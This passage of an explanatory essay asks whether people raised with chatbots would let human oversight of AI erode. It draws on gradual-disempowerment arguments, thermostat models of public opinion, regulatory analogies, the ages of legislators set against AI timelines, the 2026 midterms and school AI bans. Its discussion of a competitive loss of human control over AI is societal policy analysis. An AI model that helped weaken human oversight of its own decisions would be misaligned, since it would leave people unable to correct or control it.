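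A law could require the review anyway, which is where public attitudes matter. Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and social norms that favour human control. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that accept the cost may lose power to those that don't. A generation that saw little point in human judgement would be less willing to accept the cost of such rules. Its deference would make it harder to stop a loss of control that competition had started.

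This argument about incentives is hard to test in advance. Its main historical comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. This suggests that the state of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters a great deal.

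### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People who lose work or autonomy tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also cites reactance, the tendency to resist perceived threats to one's freedom. These examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it works. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a bloc to defend it.

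Political scientists have a more precise account of how the public responds to policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, developed it for government spending. People want more spending when there is less than they would like, and their demand falls as spending rises. Applied to AI, the model is

demand for stricter rules = preferred strictness − actual strictness.

Suppose the public wants rules of strictness 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the actual rules are at 50. Demand for stricter rules is the difference, 10. If oversight lapses and strictness falls to 30, demand rises to 30, and politicians who want votes have more reason to act. This contradicts the forecast's claim that checks will disappear because nobody insists on them.

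However, the public can also come to prefer weaker rules. If growing up with chatbots lowered preferred strictness from 60 to 40, demand would be back at 10 with the rules still at 30, and pressure for stricter rules would end once the rules reached 40. The thermostat effect moves policy toward what people want, even if they come to want less oversight. There is little sign of such a change so far. About three-quarters of every generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers say the government regulates AI too little.

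People also have to notice that policy has changed. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that news coverage gives the public a good indication of where spending is heading, and that the whole public responds, including people who follow politics less closely. But governments publish budgets every year, whereas a hospital could stop having a second doctor read its scans without announcing it, and the change may not make the news until a patient sues.

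Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that public opinion behaves like a thermostat on issues that divide the parties, but that changing social values produce long-term trends. Regulation of AI looks more like a party issue, because Democrats and Republicans differ on it far more than the generations do. Reliance on AI for advice or comfort may be more like a social value. Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi (2019) describe a rival school of thought in which people's attitudes come to match the institutions they live under. If that happened with AI, people could get used to weak oversight and no longer want it strengthened.

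Familiarity with AI may make people more critical of it rather than more trusting. Stewart and Tanner cite a survey in which adults under 30, the most pessimistic age group, were also the most likely to have heard a lot about AI (62%). Among employed Gen Z, the share who thought AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Americans in their thirties and forties use chatbots just as much and are less pessimistic. People who are critical of AI may still accept its answers without checking them, but they are unlikely to vote against rules for the companies that make it.

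### Rules for things people trust

Most passengers trust airliners and most patients trust their prescriptions, yet governments regulate both strictly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. The agencies' inspectors don't need the public to be suspicious to do their jobs. People may even trust planes partly because inspectors check them.

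This arrangement can still fail. Oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX weakened because the FAA delegated much of the safety work to Boeing itself. After two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, public alarm helped restore oversight. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

AI would be harder to regulate this way because bad advice spread across thousands of conversations may never be recognized as a single event, as a crash would be. Expert agencies also depend on legislators for their powers and budgets, so public opinion still affects oversight, but more slowly. These agencies rely on experts, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58% of AI experts expected AI to make people better at difficult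 decisions, compared with 37% of the public. Regulators might be more cautious than these experts, who included industry leaders.

### Who will be in charge

Legislators are much older than the people they represent. When the Congress elected in 2024 took office, the median member of the House was about 57 and the median senator about 65, while the median American was about 39. In Britain, the average age of the MPs elected in 2024 was about 50, and the median Briton was about 41. Voters also tend to be older than the adult population as a whole. In the US, people aged 50 and over cast roughly six in ten votes in the 2022 midterms, although they were less than half of all adults.

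If the mix of ages in each legislature stays the same, people born in 2015 or later will make up half of the House of Commons in about 2065, half of the US House in about 2072 and half of the US Senate in about 2080. They will reach half of the Senate about 16 years after they become half of American adults.

AI may advance much faster than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with research.

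The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events.

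This table compares these dates with the ages of people who grew up with chatbots, assuming that 1.6% of adults are replaced each year from 2033:

| Year | What the forecasters expect | Age of people born in 2015 | Share of US adults born in 2015 or later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | 12 | 0 |
| 2039 | Experts' 25% point for the broader milestone | 24 | 10 |
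| 2047 | Superforecasters' median | 32 | 22 |
| 2050 | Experts' median | 35 | 27 |
| 2065 | Experts' 75% point | 50 | 51 |

If the AI Futures Project's timeline is right, people who learned to read, write and argue long before ChatGPT will decide how to control the most powerful systems. The Congress elected in November 2026 will be in office, and nobody born in 2015 will be old enough to vote. Growing up with chatbots would therefore not be the cause of any failure of oversight at that point.

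On the experts' median date, the chatbot generation would be a sizeable minority of voters but would hold few seats in Congress. They would be in charge only if the milestone arrived late. Multiplying the 80% by the experts' 75% point gives roughly a 60% chance that it arrives by 2065, and a 40% chance that it comes later or not at all this century.

The panel's dates are probably too late. It answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's estimate. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. There is also reason to be cautious about Lifland and colleagues' work, because they wrote quickly, warn of possible modelling errors, and less than three months earlier had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance.

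Early decisions can also outlast the people who make them. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a contest between railway companies over the width of their tracks. AI rules that legislators write in the late 2020s might similarly shape what the chatbot generation can change when it is old enough to make the laws.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan takes the result as support for limits on AI (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

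*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also rejected the industry's position on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres, across ten states. CBS News (2026) reported that Ohio voters who opposed data centres in their own communities backed the winning Senate candidate. These votes are weaker evidence about oversight than they seem, because people may oppose a data centre for environmental reasons, and blocking one doesn't require anybody to check what an AI system does.

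By Gage's count, political groups that favour AI safety or oppose the big AI companies spent $44.4 million and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, so the results don't show that voters overcame the industry's money, either.

Young voters strongly favoured the party whose supporters most want AI regulation, but AI probably wasn't the reason. *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (Deckman, 2026) reports that 73% of voters under 30 backed Democrats and 25% backed Republicans in early exit polls. The split was already 72% to 23% in the 2018 midterms, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

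Congress's next move will be a better test. Hashim expects it to pass a bill early in 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though the president would still have to sign it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the pressure to deliver will divide the Democrats and that voters will judge the results in 2028. The thermostat model predicts that demand for regulation will fall after a strong law passes. If demand falls without a law, people may be getting used to unregulated AI.

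### Adults who decide how children use AI

Older generations also influence how much AI the next one grows up with. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City, the largest US school district, had announced a ban on generative AI use by elementary and middle school students, and that Los Angeles, the second largest, had announced a moratorium for all students. Officials who grew up without chatbots chose these limits, whereas the forecast takes children's exposure to AI as given.

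The bans may not change that exposure much. The two districts teach less than 3% of American public school pupils, and children can still use chatbots at home. It is also unclear whether learning without AI would make them more careful with it as adults, since growing up without computers gave older people no clear advantage in the experiments with alarms. Pupils might even learn to use chatbots without a teacher to point out the mistakes.
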